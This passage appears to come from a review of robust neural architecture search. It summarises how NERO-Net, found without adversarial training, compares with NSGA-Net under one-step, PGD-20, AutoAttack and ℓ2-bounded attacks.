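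In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço searched for robust designs without adversarial training, in keeping with their criticism of earlier architecture studies. They started from NSGA-Net, a small network from an earlier automated search, and favoured candidates that kept the most accuracy under a one-step attack.

The winning network, NERO-Net, reached 47.88% under the one-step attack without adversarial training, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net, but only 0.13% under PGD-20. The group then trained both networks adversarially. NERO-Net's reported AutoAttack score of 40.40% covers only images that it classified correctly before the attack. Over the whole test set, it scored 33.96%, while NSGA-Net scored about 40% with an eighth of the parameters.

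NERO-Net did better than NSGA-Net against ℓ2-bounded attacks, and a training recipe suited to its larger size might have improved its other scores. But the search did not find a network that benefits more from adversarial training than the one it started from. This supports the earlier studies' method of testing each design with the kind of training it would eventually need.
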